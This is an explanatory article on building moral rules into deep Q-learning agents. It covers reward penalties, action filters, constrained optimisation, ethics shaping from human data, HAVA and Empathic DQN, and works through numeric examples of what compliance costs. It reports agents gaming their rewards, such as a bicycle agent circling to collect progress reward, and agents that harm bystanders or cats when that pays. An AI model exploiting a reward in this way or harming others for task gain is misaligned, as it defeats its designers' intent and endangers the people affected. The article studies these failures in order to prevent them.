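# Moral constraints in deep Q-learning agents: how they are imposed and what they cost in task performance

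## How a deep Q-network learns and where a moral rule can enter

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward each available action will bring in the long run. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The best-known DQNs learned to play Atari video games from little more than the screen image and the score. Anything the score leaves out has no influence on such an agent. For example, a well-trained agent will run over a bystander who stands on the shortest route to the points if the game deducts no points for doing so.

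Since the mid-2010s, researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically, have tried to fix this by building moral rules into reinforcement learning. The rules act at different points in the process, and some lower the agent's score far more than others. The learning method comes first, then a small worked example of how much obeying a rule lowers the score, then the experiments one by one.

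### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. "Markov" means the present state contains everything from the past that helps predict the next state and reward. This condition matters for ethics as well as performance. If the state does not record who owns a loaf of bread, the agent cannot learn to leave other people's bread alone, however heavily its designer penalises theft.

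The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot crossing a grid to a charging station. The robot receives +10 at the station, −1 for every step and −5 for hitting a wall. The step penalty makes short paths better than long ones. The designer chooses all of these numbers, and the textbook calls the reward "part of the model, not a fact of nature". A moral penalty would be another number in the reward that the designer chooses.

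A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions in each state, and the return is the total reward it collects in one episode, from the start of the task to its end. During learning, later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, the value in the main Atari experiments, a penalty that arrives 100 steps after the act that caused it counts for 37 per cent of its full size, so harms that surface late have less influence on what the agent learns.

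The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted future reward expected after taking action a in state s. Q-learning estimates it on the assumption that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. An agent with correct Q-values has no need to plan, since it can simply take the action with the highest Q-value wherever it finds itself. Q-learning approaches the correct values by repeated correction. After each step it applies the update

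Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far each correction goes. The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the learning target: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best next action. Since the target contains the agent's own estimate for the next state, the effect of a penalty travels backwards one step at a time, from the place where the harm occurs to the decision that led there.

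### What the deep network adds

Plain, or tabular, Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Atari games have too many possible screens for such a table. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) replaced it with a neural network that takes the last four frames as input and outputs a Q-value for every action at once. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) extended the work from seven games to 49, and its agent reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. "DQN" now usually refers to the 2015 version.

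Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the learning target and the current estimate. Without safeguards, training can diverge for two reasons. Consecutive frames are similar, so the network trains on long runs of nearly identical data, and every change to the weights also changes the target. The 2015 design addresses the first problem with a replay memory that stores the last million transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The network trains on small random samples from this memory. The design addresses the second problem by computing the targets with a target network, a copy of the main network that is refreshed only at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes.

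The learning algorithm samples all transitions in the replay memory with equal probability and overwrites the oldest, whatever their importance. If violations (events that break the experimenters' moral rule) are rare, the network seldom trains on them. Once the agent has learned to avoid violations, newer transitions replace the remaining examples in memory.

The agent must sometimes try actions that look bad in order to discover good ones. DQN does this with ε-greedy exploration: it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. In their Atari work, Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, and they set it to 0.05 when testing the finished agents. Random actions would still occasionally lead an agent to harm someone accidentally, even if its Q-values were perfect and its penalty perfectly chosen.

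DQN cannot be expected to learn perfect Q-values. Tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under standard conditions, but *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that DQN loses this guarantee. DQN also tends to overestimate Q-values, because the maximum in the target favours actions the network has overrated. Double DQN, the subject of *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), uses one network to select the next action and the other to evaluate it, which removes part of the bias according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025).

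Some of the experiments use algorithms related to DQN. SARSA calculates its target using the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the highest Q-value available. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, using freshly gathered experience, and clips its objective to discourage large changes in a single update.

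### Four places for a moral rule

The most obvious place to add a moral rule is the reward. The designer subtracts a penalty for each violation without changing the learning algorithm, and updates to the Q-values carry the penalty back to earlier decisions. This is a form of reward shaping, which means adding a term to the task reward to change what the agent learns or how fast it learns. The agent must normally commit violations in training before it can learn to avoid them. Because the penalty is subtracted from the task reward, the agent will still learn to commit a violation if doing so earns enough task reward to outweigh the penalty.

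A rule can also enter the learning target without changing the reward. The designer might leave forbidden actions out of the maximum, so that no state gains value from them. The target can change what an agent learns even when the rewards stay the same, as in a standard example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), where an agent walks beside a cliff. The shortest path runs along the edge, and random exploratory moves sometimes throw the agent over. Q-learning settles on the edge path because its target assumes the best next action. SARSA learns a path further from the edge because its target includes the agent's own random moves.

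A moral rule can also enter later, when the agent chooses an action. In this method, called policy shaping, the designer trains the Q-values on the task alone and then changes the scores or probabilities the agent uses to choose, for instance by ranking actions by Q(s, a) minus an estimate of harm. Policy shaping can work on an agent that somebody else has already trained.

Finally, the designer can restrict which actions are allowed. An action filter, also called a shield, removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. It also applies to random exploration, so a correct filter prevents violations from the first step of training. Building a correct filter is difficult because some component must recognise a forbidden action before the agent takes it, and every state must offer at least one permitted action.

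### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes. The shortcut takes two steps, the second of which harms someone. The detour takes five steps and harms no one. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. The shortcut is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the detour 10 − 5 = 5, so the unconstrained agent takes the shortcut.

A moral penalty p for the harm reduces the shortcut's value to 8 − p, so the best policy switches to the detour only when p exceeds 3. Raising the penalty further, even to 3,000, has no effect on the best policy, because an agent on the detour never incurs it. The performance loss from compliance, defined as the unconstrained agent's return minus the constrained agent's return on the same task, is 8 − 5 = 3 however large the penalty becomes.

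Other ways of imposing the rule can fail even in this example. One is to add a filter to the trained, unconstrained agent that blocks only the harmful second step. The Q-value for entering the shortcut is still 8, because the maximum in the learning target included the step that is now forbidden. The agent enters, cannot go forward, steps back, and enters again until the episode runs out. Retraining with the forbidden step left out of the maximum fixes this, because entering is then worth 3 (two wasted steps followed by the detour) and taking the detour at once is worth 5.

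Reward clipping is a worse problem because it can make a moral penalty ineffective, however large the penalty is. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward in training to +1 and every negative one to −1 so that the same training parameters would suit all games. They noted that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Under this scheme, the detour yields four steps at −1 and a last step at +1, for a total of −3. The shortcut yields −1 for its first step and at worst −1 for its second, for a total of at least −2, so it always scores higher than the detour. If a researcher adds a moral penalty to a standard Atari agent without removing the clipping, the penalty may be much weaker than intended.

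### Caps and multipliers

Choosing p by hand requires knowing that the threshold is 3, which nobody knows in advance for a real task. The constrained Markov decision process lets the designer specify a tolerated level of harm instead. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual form, which goes back to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. It adds to the ordinary process a cost function and a threshold d. With violations as the cost, the problem is to

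maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π and C(π) its expected discounted number of violations. The common method of solution, Lagrangian relaxation, turns the cap into a price. It looks for the policy that maximises, and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

J(π) − λ ( C(π) − d ).

For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the agent in effect trains on reward minus a moral penalty of λ per violation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that an ordinary reinforcement learning method can therefore train the agent while a second process adjusts λ. According to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), λ tends to rise when the agent exceeds the cap and fall when it does not.

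In the shortcut example, an agent that takes the shortcut with probability q has an expected return of 5 + 3q and commits q violations on average. If average violations are capped at 0.1, the agent does best with q = 0.1, which gives an expected return of 5.3. The multiplier is 3, the reward given up for each violation avoided. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise interprets a high multiplier as a sign that the agent sacrifices much reward to keep a cost down.

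But no fixed penalty reliably produces that policy. The agent always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 3 and never takes it if the penalty is above 3. At exactly 3 the two routes tie, but a greedy DQN picks a single action in each state, so it cannot mix them in the required proportion. A cap of zero avoids this problem, and most people would want that cap for serious harms. A cap on the average also permits harm in one episode out of ten, which makes it more suitable for limiting gearbox wear than for preventing assault.

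### Added rewards that leave behaviour alone

Not every addition to the reward changes what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind that provably does not. Assign to every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each step's reward the term

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole episode, these terms mostly cancel, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Their sum is the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. If designers set the potential of every terminal state to zero, the sum is −Φ of the starting state, whatever route the agent took. Every policy's total then shifts by the same constant, so the best policy does not change.

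The result addressed a problem that had occurred in practice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a simulated bicycle agent that Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly. With potentials, riding in circles earns no extra reward in total.

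The same protection prevents a moral rule from changing the agent's behaviour. Suppose a designer marks the middle square of the shortcut as a bad place to be by giving it a potential of −100. The agent loses 100 on entering the square but gains 100 on leaving it for the goal, whose potential is zero, so the shortcut is still worth 8. To change behaviour, a moral term must impose a penalty that later steps do not cancel.

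Ng and his colleagues proved that adding a reward term that is not potential-based may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the task. Bahrpeyma warns against reading this too strongly, since other terms can also preserve the best policy in particular tasks, even though only potential-based terms are guaranteed to do so under all possible dynamics. For example, a penalty of 2 on the shortcut is not potential-based, but the agent still takes the shortcut and incurs the penalty.

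### Forgone reward and learning loss

The cost of 3 in the example is all forgone reward, which no agent can earn while obeying the rule. Real agents often do worse. If the constrained agent wanders and takes seven steps to reach the goal, its return is 3 and its cost of compliance is 5. That cost consists of 3 in forgone reward and 2 in learning loss, the amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy the rule allows. Better training can recover the learning loss, but only a laxer rule can recover the forgone reward.

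Potential-based shaping with a good potential may help the agent find the detour sooner without weakening the prohibition, because the choice of potential affects how fast an agent learns, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

Once the penalty exceeds 3, its size no longer affects forgone reward, but it can greatly affect learning loss. Suppose the detour passes once beside a harmful square, one move in twenty is random, and one direction in four leads into harm. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 80. A SARSA agent accounts for its own random moves, so a penalty of 80 lowers the detour's expected return by about 1, and a penalty of 800 lowers it by about 10. If there is also a wider route of eight steps, worth 2, the agent stays on the five-step detour at the smaller penalty and takes the wider route at the larger one.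 The larger penalty therefore raises the agent's cost of compliance from 3 to 6, and the additional 3 is learning loss.

This is one reason to interpret measured costs carefully, and there are two others. The comparison must use task reward alone, since a return with penalties already subtracted mixes harm with performance. The baseline may also be poor. If the unconstrained DQN has learned badly and earns 6 instead of 8, a perfectly obedient agent earning 5 appears to lose only 1. Both optimal returns are known in the shortcut example, but they usually can't be computed for a large video game, which makes the two parts of the cost hard to separate. A low cost should also be checked against the agent's violations, because an agent that takes the shortcut and incurs the penalty has a cost of compliance of zero.

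### What researchers have tried

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review revised in September 2025, comes closest to a full count of this work. It covers only papers published before 4 January 2024, so it leaves out the newest experiments. The reviewers started with 605 search results and kept 62 according to the text, or 48 according to the caption of the selection diagram. The counts below are best read as rough proportions, and some papers appear in more than one category.

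Researchers most often add ethics to an agent by modifying its reward function. The review lists 22 papers that do this, 8 that modify the policy, 3 the value function and 2 the objective function, while 4 others include a change to the set of actions. Fourteen papers use what the reviewers call regular reinforcement learning, which includes deep Q-learning as well as simpler and more elaborate methods. Another 13 use multi-objective learning, which keeps the ethical reward separate from the task reward, and 7 use inverse reinforcement learning or its variants, which infer a reward from demonstrated behaviour. Only 3 use constrained or safe reinforcement learning by name, although the reviewers observe that many of the others could be reformulated that way.

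The environments are mostly small. In ten papers, the agent moves around a world where its goal conflicts with some value, such as a version of Pac-Man where eating the ghosts is wrong, or a "public civility game" where the agent must carry rubbish to a bin and not throw it at others. Seven are about sharing resources fairly among several agents, and six use abstract worlds with forbidden or preferred states. Two run moderately sophisticated simulations of electricity grids and financial markets. The remaining ten fit none of these groups.

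Vishwanath and colleagues found that very few teams used the same environment, and that most compared their ethical agent with a baseline that had no ethical component, rarely with another team's method. A 10-point loss in task performance in one team's gridworld therefore cannot be compared with a 10-point loss in another's. Each loss has to be interpreted within its own experiment, alongside the violations that the constraint prevented.

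## Ethics shaping: rewards drawn from how people behave

Designers who use moral penalties must list the harms in advance and put a number on each. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) tried to avoid this work. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve. Joggers and shoppers, for example, both avoid trampling on babies and will usually stop for someone who is hurt. Records of ordinary behaviour should therefore reflect ethical rules, even if nobody in them was doing the agent's task. Such records are easier to collect than the data for inverse reinforcement learning, which must show people performing the task itself, preferably well.

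### From recorded actions to a human policy

The data are pairs, each consisting of a state and the action a person took there. Wu and Lin count every pair as a vote that the action was right. They turn the votes into probabilities with a formula that Griffith and colleagues devised in 2013 for feedback from human trainers:

Pr_H(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j)

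Here Δ(s, a) is the number of votes for action a minus the number against, and C is the confidence placed in the votes, 0.95 in the experiments. Because the records contain only votes in favour, Wu and Lin shift the Δ values in each state so that they average zero. The formula then simplifies to (C / (1 − C))^Δ, which is 19^Δ when C is 0.95.

The resulting human policy estimates which action is right, and its probabilities can differ greatly from the share of people who took each action. Suppose three people turned left at a corner and one turned right. After the shift, Δ is +1 for left and −1 for right, so left is 19² = 361 times as probable as right. The policy therefore gives left a probability of 99.7 per cent, although only 75 per cent of people turned left.

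### A penalty, a bonus and a gap between them

The agent's Q-values must also become probabilities before anyone can compare the two policies. Wu and Lin use the Boltzmann distribution, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/T), where T is a constant. They then measure the gap between the agent's policy Pr_Q and the human policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

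D = Σ Pr_Q(a | s) log ( Pr_Q(a | s) / Pr_H(a | s) )

where the sum runs over all actions. D is zero if the two policies agree exactly, and large if the agent favours actions that people hardly ever take. The shaping term added to the task reward is

- −c_n D, if Pr_H(a | s) is below a threshold τ_n and the agent's probability for a is higher than the human one
- +c_p D, if Pr_H(a | s) is above a threshold τ_p and the agent's probability for a is lower than the human one
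- 0 in all other cases.

The designer sets τ_n close to zero and τ_p high. The penalty then applies to acts that people almost never commit, such as hurting a bystander, and the bonus to acts they nearly always perform, such as helping the injured. Choices between the thresholds vary with people's goals, and for these the agent receives only the task reward.

Unlike a fixed moral penalty, this one shrinks as the agent improves. In a state with two actions, one of which people choose 1 per cent of the time, D is 3.8 when the agent's probability of choosing that action is 90 per cent, 1.6 at 50 per cent and 0.14 at 10 per cent. If the harmful action earns extra task reward, the penalty may become too small before the agent stops choosing it, so the designer still has to find a large enough c_n.

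### Three experiments with SARSA

Wu and Lin tested the method on SARSA, not on a DQN, although they expect it to work with other learners. They tuned the shaped and unshaped agents separately and compared the best of each. They present results as learning curves, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid to fetch milk from the opposite corner. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other step. The room holds 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it, while moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither affects the task reward. With shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It also helped more babies than the simulated humans whose data it learned from. Wu and Lin explain that those humans reacted only to babies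 next to them, whereas the robot's Q-values carried the bonus back to earlier steps, which let it plan a route. The number of steps to the milk converged much as it did without shaping.

The map helps explain why the robot forgoes so little reward. It has 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, so the robot can often avoid one baby or visit another without lengthening its journey. When a shortest route also obeys the rule, the robot forgoes no reward.

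The agent has less freedom in the driving tasks. It drives faster than the other traffic on a five-lane road, losing 20 for a collision and gaining 0.5 for driving straight. In Driving and Avoiding, injured cats lie in some lanes. Shaping significantly reduced the number of cats hit, and collisions and task reward did not differ significantly. In Driving and Rescuing, the agent picks up trapped elderly people with dementia by driving through their positions. Shaping significantly increased the number of rescues and left collisions about the same, but task reward fell slightly. The agent can avoid a cat by using any other lane, but it must enter a person's lane to rescue them, and each lane change forgoes the 0.5 for driving straight.

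### Rules built into the data

Wu and Lin generated all of the "human" data with random walks that followed ethical rules. In the milk task, the walkers avoided quiet babies and went to adjacent crying ones with probability 0.95. The experiments therefore show that the shaping term can teach an agent a rule contained in the data. The method also depends on records of real behaviour containing the rule, which the experiments don't test.

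Driving is an obvious place to doubt that human behaviour is a good guide to ethics. In free-flowing traffic in 2024, 43 per cent of cars exceeded the limit on Britain's 30 mph roads and 44 per cent did so on motorways, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. If the human policy simply copied these shares, speeding would be too common to penalise and too rare to reward. Wu and Lin's formula works more like a majority vote. With 57 drivers in 100 keeping to the limit, it would give speeding a probability near zero and the agent would learn not to speed, but if most drivers were speeding, the agent would learn to speed too.

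*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) also questions how far such a dataset shows ethical conduct, and adds that the method does not handle norms that change over time. Wu and Lin did suggest handling such changes by keeping a queue of records for each state so that old customs drop out, but they did not include this in their experiments.

Real recordings have since proved useful in a related method. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. (The recordings follow the self-driving car in each scene, which the researchers count as human demonstration.) They then used PPO to train a driver against copies of itself, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitator. Among replayed human traffic,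 the rate of at-fault collisions fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent, and the share of runs completed safely stayed at about 97 per cent. The share of runs that left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, and episodes took 64 steps on average instead of 38, a delay the completion score doesn't measure. Because the task reward already penalised collisions, the experiment shows that real data can make a driver more careful but doesn't show that they can supply a moral rule missing from the reward.

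Imitation is also least reliable in situations that the human records don't cover. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that in an unprecedented situation, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close, in KL terms, to a Bayesian imitator of trusted people, even if those people would never act that way. The imitator can't rule out actions it knows too little about, and the agent can exploit that uncertainty. Ethics shaping has a simpler gap, which is that the agent receives no moral signal in a state that nobody visited. Every Δ there is zero and the human policy rates all actions equally, so no action passes either threshold.

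### HAVA: written rules above learned norms

*HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines norms learned from data with written rules that take priority over them. Its main experiment uses a DQN with three refinements: double Q-learning, a duelling network that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, and noisy network weights that drive exploration.

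The written rules cover safety and law and work as an action filter. If the agent picks a forbidden action, the system carries out the closest permitted one. The learned norms cover social conduct, and the agent may break them at a price. That price depends on the agent's reputation w, a number between 0 and 1 that records how well it has complied. After each step,

w ← min ( w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ )

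where δ is 1 if the chosen action satisfied both sets of norms and falls towards 0 the further the action strayed from either. One bad action can destroy a reputation at once, while recovery is gradual. Regaining a full reputation from zero takes four compliant steps at α = 10 and 45 at α = 0.1. HAVA multiplies positive task rewards by w and negative ones by 2 − w, so an agent in disgrace earns nothing for progress and pays double for every cost. The state includes w, which lets the agent learn what its reputation is worth.

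A small grid example shows how α affects the reward an agent loses by following a social norm, in this case one that forbids walking on the lawn. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. Without any weighting, the most direct route over the lawn would have a discounted return of about 90. Varys and colleagues calculate that weighting reduces this to 86 at α = 10 and to only 15 at α = 5, where the agent's reputation recovers too slowly to be restored before it reaches the goal. The route around the lawn has a return of 67 at every α, and it becomes the best of the three routes they compare once α falls to 1.2. The agent then forgoes a return of about 23 by complying, and lowering α further does not increase this loss.

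The DQN learned to drive through a busy junction in the traffic simulator SUMO, where it had to give way to a crossing vehicle and received more reward for driving faster. The written rules were a 50 km/h limit and a standard driving model that prevents crashes. A second network learned the range of normal speeds from simulated drivers, and the agent's reputation fell to zero if its speed was more than 1 km/h outside that range.

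| Driver | Steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | about 150 | legal, with abrupt acceleration |
| Learned norms only | about 160 | normal acceleration, but failed to give way |
| HAVA, α = 10 or 0.5 | about 200 | faster than the simulated drivers |
| HAVA, α = 0.1 | about 225 | waited much as the simulated drivers did |
| Simulated drivers | 217 to 225 | waited for the crossing vehicle |

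Social norms added about 75 steps, or seven and a half seconds, to a crossing that took 15 seconds under the written rules alone. Some of the delay may come from imperfect learning, since the fastest simulated drivers needed only 217 steps. Varys and colleagues did not test an agent free of both the written rules and the social norms, so the full effect of compliance on performance is unknown.

These "human" drivers were synthetic too. They followed the same driving model as the written rules, with varied top speeds and accelerations. Some of them broke the speed limit, and the agent trained on learned norms alone came to do the same. HAVA's filter blocks such errors if someone has written the relevant rule. It doesn't block conduct that is legal but antisocial, and Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may adopt such conduct if it appears in the data.

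### Other sources of the moral signal

Most of the algorithms that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed do not specify who decides what is right. Often the programmer decides, and the outcome then depends heavily on the reward values chosen. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, had one programmer write five reward functions for each of three drone tasks and trained agents on them with tabular Q-learning. The results varied widely. They also derived rewards from models that specialists already use, such as predator-prey equations for a flight over a game reserve. The agent trained on those equations disturbed no wildlife in any of five gridworlds, whereas agents with hand-set rewards often did. For delivering a defibrillator, the model-based reward only equalled the best hand-set one. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers scored the disaster and medical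 flights with the same formulas that supplied the rewards.

The shaping reward can also come from a language model. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rate events from −10 to 10 and added the ratings to the reward of a tabular Q-learning agent. An agent without the ratings broke a vase on its shortest path 215 times in 300 test episodes, while the shaped agent never did. A second grid showed a problem with adding up the ratings. One route led through a person, whose death GPT-3.5 rated at −10, and the other led through ten vases rated at −3 each, so the totals favoured killing the person. Wang then also had GPT-3.5 compare whole episodes and raised the Q-values along the preferred one, and the agent learned to avoid the person.

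*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) used PPO on Wu and Lin's milk and rescue tasks to compare hand-set rewards, programmed "human" feedback, and ratings from GPT-4o-mini prompted to judge by five ethical traditions. Hand-set rewards worked best in the milk task, where the language model sometimes chose to walk through a sleeping baby because the milk lay in that direction. In the rescue task, both kinds of feedback caused more collisions than task training alone, an increase that Wu and Lin had not seen with their different shaping term. A hand-set reward of 400 per rescue saved the most people but led to excessive collisions.

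In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO agent on human preferences about unavoidable car crashes, intending it to minimise casualties. But the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to steering harm towards someone else, and the agent learned to sacrifice itself in about half the scenarios. It chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5 per cent of test cases. The preferences came from just two raters, so different raters might have produced a different agent.

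## Empathic DQN: valuing the other agent's position

A moral signal can also come from the agent's own experience. A robot that has damaged itself in a fall learns that falls are bad for it, and it could reasonably assume that they are bad for most other bodies too. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) applies this idea in an extension of DQN called Empathic DQN, loosely inspired by the golden rule. It estimates how well another agent is doing by the reward the learning agent would expect in its place.

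The learning agent shares its environment with agents that do not learn and whose rewards it cannot observe. The designer sets only a selfishness weight, β, between 0 and 1, and does not have to list harms or assign penalties to them.

### Two networks and a swapped state

Empathic DQN trains two networks. The first, Q, is an ordinary DQN that learns from the task reward alone. The second, Q_emp, chooses the actions. Each step of training works as follows:

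1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_emp value, or a random one while exploring, and observes its reward r and the next state s′.
2. Training moves Q towards the usual target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
3. The program constructs a swapped state s*, in which the learning agent and the other agent have changed places.
4. The program finds the highest Q-value in the swapped state and uses it as an estimate of the other agent's prospects.
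5. Training moves Q_emp towards a weighted average of the two values:

y_emp = β y + (1 − β) γ max Q(s*, a′)

At β = 1 the agent behaves as a plain DQN, and at β = 0 it chooses actions only by the estimated value of the other agent's position. The moral rule enters through the second network's learning target, and the task reward is unchanged.

Some illustrative numbers show how β decides what the agent does. Let γ be 0.99. A harmless action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 50, so its own target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. The swapped state is worth 20, or 19.8 after discounting. A harmful action earns 5.5 and leads to an equally good state, which gives it an own target of 55, but it removes the other agent, whose value drops to 0. With β at 0.5, the harmless action has an empathic target of 35.15 and the harmful one 27.5, so the agent spares the other. With β at 0.9, the targets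 are 47.43 and 49.5, and the agent does harm. The switch comes where the agent's weighted gain equals the other's weighted loss:

4.5 β = 19.8 (1 − β), which gives β ≈ 0.81.

Dividing the empathic target by β shows that the agent in effect adds (1 − β)/β times the other agent's value to its own. The loss of 19.8 therefore acts like a moral penalty of 19.8 at β = 0.5 but only 2.2 at β = 0.9, which is less than the 4.5 the agent gains from the harm.

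This penalty, unlike a fixed one, depends on how much the other agent has to lose. If the other agent is already in trouble, so that its swapped state is worth only 5, the same harm takes away 4.95 and the switch comes at a β of about 0.52. An agent with a β of 0.7 would then spare a neighbour that is doing well but harm one that is already in trouble.

### A robot and a cat

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two small gridworlds, with five runs for each setting. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. If the two collide, whichever was above or to the right of the other harms it. The episode ends if the cat harms the robot, whereas a harmed cat leaves the room. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps, and harming the cat does not affect this reward.

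When the robot is directly above the cat, it could harm the cat. In the swapped state, the robot is underneath, where the cat has harmed it before, so the Q-value is low. The empathic target therefore falls as soon as the cat is in danger, before any collision.

The comparison included a plain DQN and a DQN with a hand-set penalty of 100 for harming the cat. As β fell, the robot harmed the cat less often, but it also learned more slowly and survived fewer steps. The hand-set penalty also reduced harm. Bussmann and colleagues explain that the cat is the only danger in the room, so unless the robot gets rid of it, the robot has to keep avoiding it for the rest of the episode while collecting the remaining reward.

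The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. This suggests that much of the performance they lost by sparing it was lost during learning, since a policy that avoids the cat earns almost as much reward as one that removes it but is harder to learn. The robots spared the cat without being told that harming cats was wrong, but they first had to be harmed by it themselves. If the cat had been unable to hurt the robot, the robot would have had no low Q-values to apply to the cat's position.

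### Sharing batteries

In the second gridworld, the robot collects batteries in a space that it shares with a human, who again moves at random. There are nine batteries. The first one an agent collects is worth 1.0 to it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on, with a separate count for the robot and the human. Bussmann and colleagues measured how evenly the two shared the rewards:

Equality = 2 × min(R_robot, R_human) / (R_robot + R_human)

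Here R is the total reward each agent has collected. The score is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one agent gets everything.

By these rules, a robot that takes all nine batteries earns 5.4 and leaves the human with nothing. If the robot takes five and the human takes four, the robot earns 4.0, which is 1.4 less, and the human earns 3.4. The equality is then 0.92.

The robot collected fewer batteries as β decreased. At β = 1 it took many of the batteries, at 0.5 the split was most equal, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer than the human. A second baseline, a DQN whose reward was multiplied by the current equality, required the designer to define fairness beforehand.

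The even split at β = 0.5 depends on the diminishing rewards. Equal weights make the agent maximise the sum of the two estimated values, and a battery adds most to that sum when it goes to whoever has fewer. If every battery were worth 1.0, every division of the nine would give the same sum, so the agent would have no reason to prefer an equal one. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that Empathic DQN is utilitarian in this respect. Rewards that measure fairness directly behave differently.

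### What the swap takes for granted

The swap is hard to carry out because the robot sees only a 5 by 5 area around itself. The program has to generate the view the robot would have from the cat's position, a step Bussmann and colleagues wrote by hand. Their program also performed the swap when the cat was out of the robot's sight, using information about the room that the robot did not have. A real robot would need to detect other agents and predict what its sensors would register from their positions. Bussmann and colleagues suggest doing this by combining object detection with a learned model of the world.

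The algorithm accounts for only the nearest other agent. It could average the values of several agents, or use the lowest, which would give priority to whoever is worst off. Bussmann and colleagues leave both options for future work.

The greatest difficulty with Empathic DQN is that it assumes others want what the learning agent wants. Physical damage is bad for nearly everyone, but a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, and a cat would not benefit from doing the same. One remedy that Bussmann and colleagues propose is the silver rule, under which the agent projects only its negative rewards onto others. This would stop it from giving others benefits they don't want, although it could still misjudge what hurts them. To treat others as they wish to be treated, the agent would have to learn their preferences.

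The swapped value also assumes that the other agent is as skilful as the robot, because Q-values are calculated for an agent that takes the best action at every step. The robot could dodge from a square where the randomly moving cat could not, so the estimate may be too high for a position that is dangerous to the cat.

### Rescues that need a detour

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, found a further weakness when they ran Empathic DQN on rescue tasks. Their six gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash any vats next to it, and in four of the gridworlds a person is trapped in a vat. Neither rescuing the person nor breaking a vat changes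 the task reward. An agent that enters a vat stays trapped until the episode ends, so it can learn the value of being trapped from its own experience.

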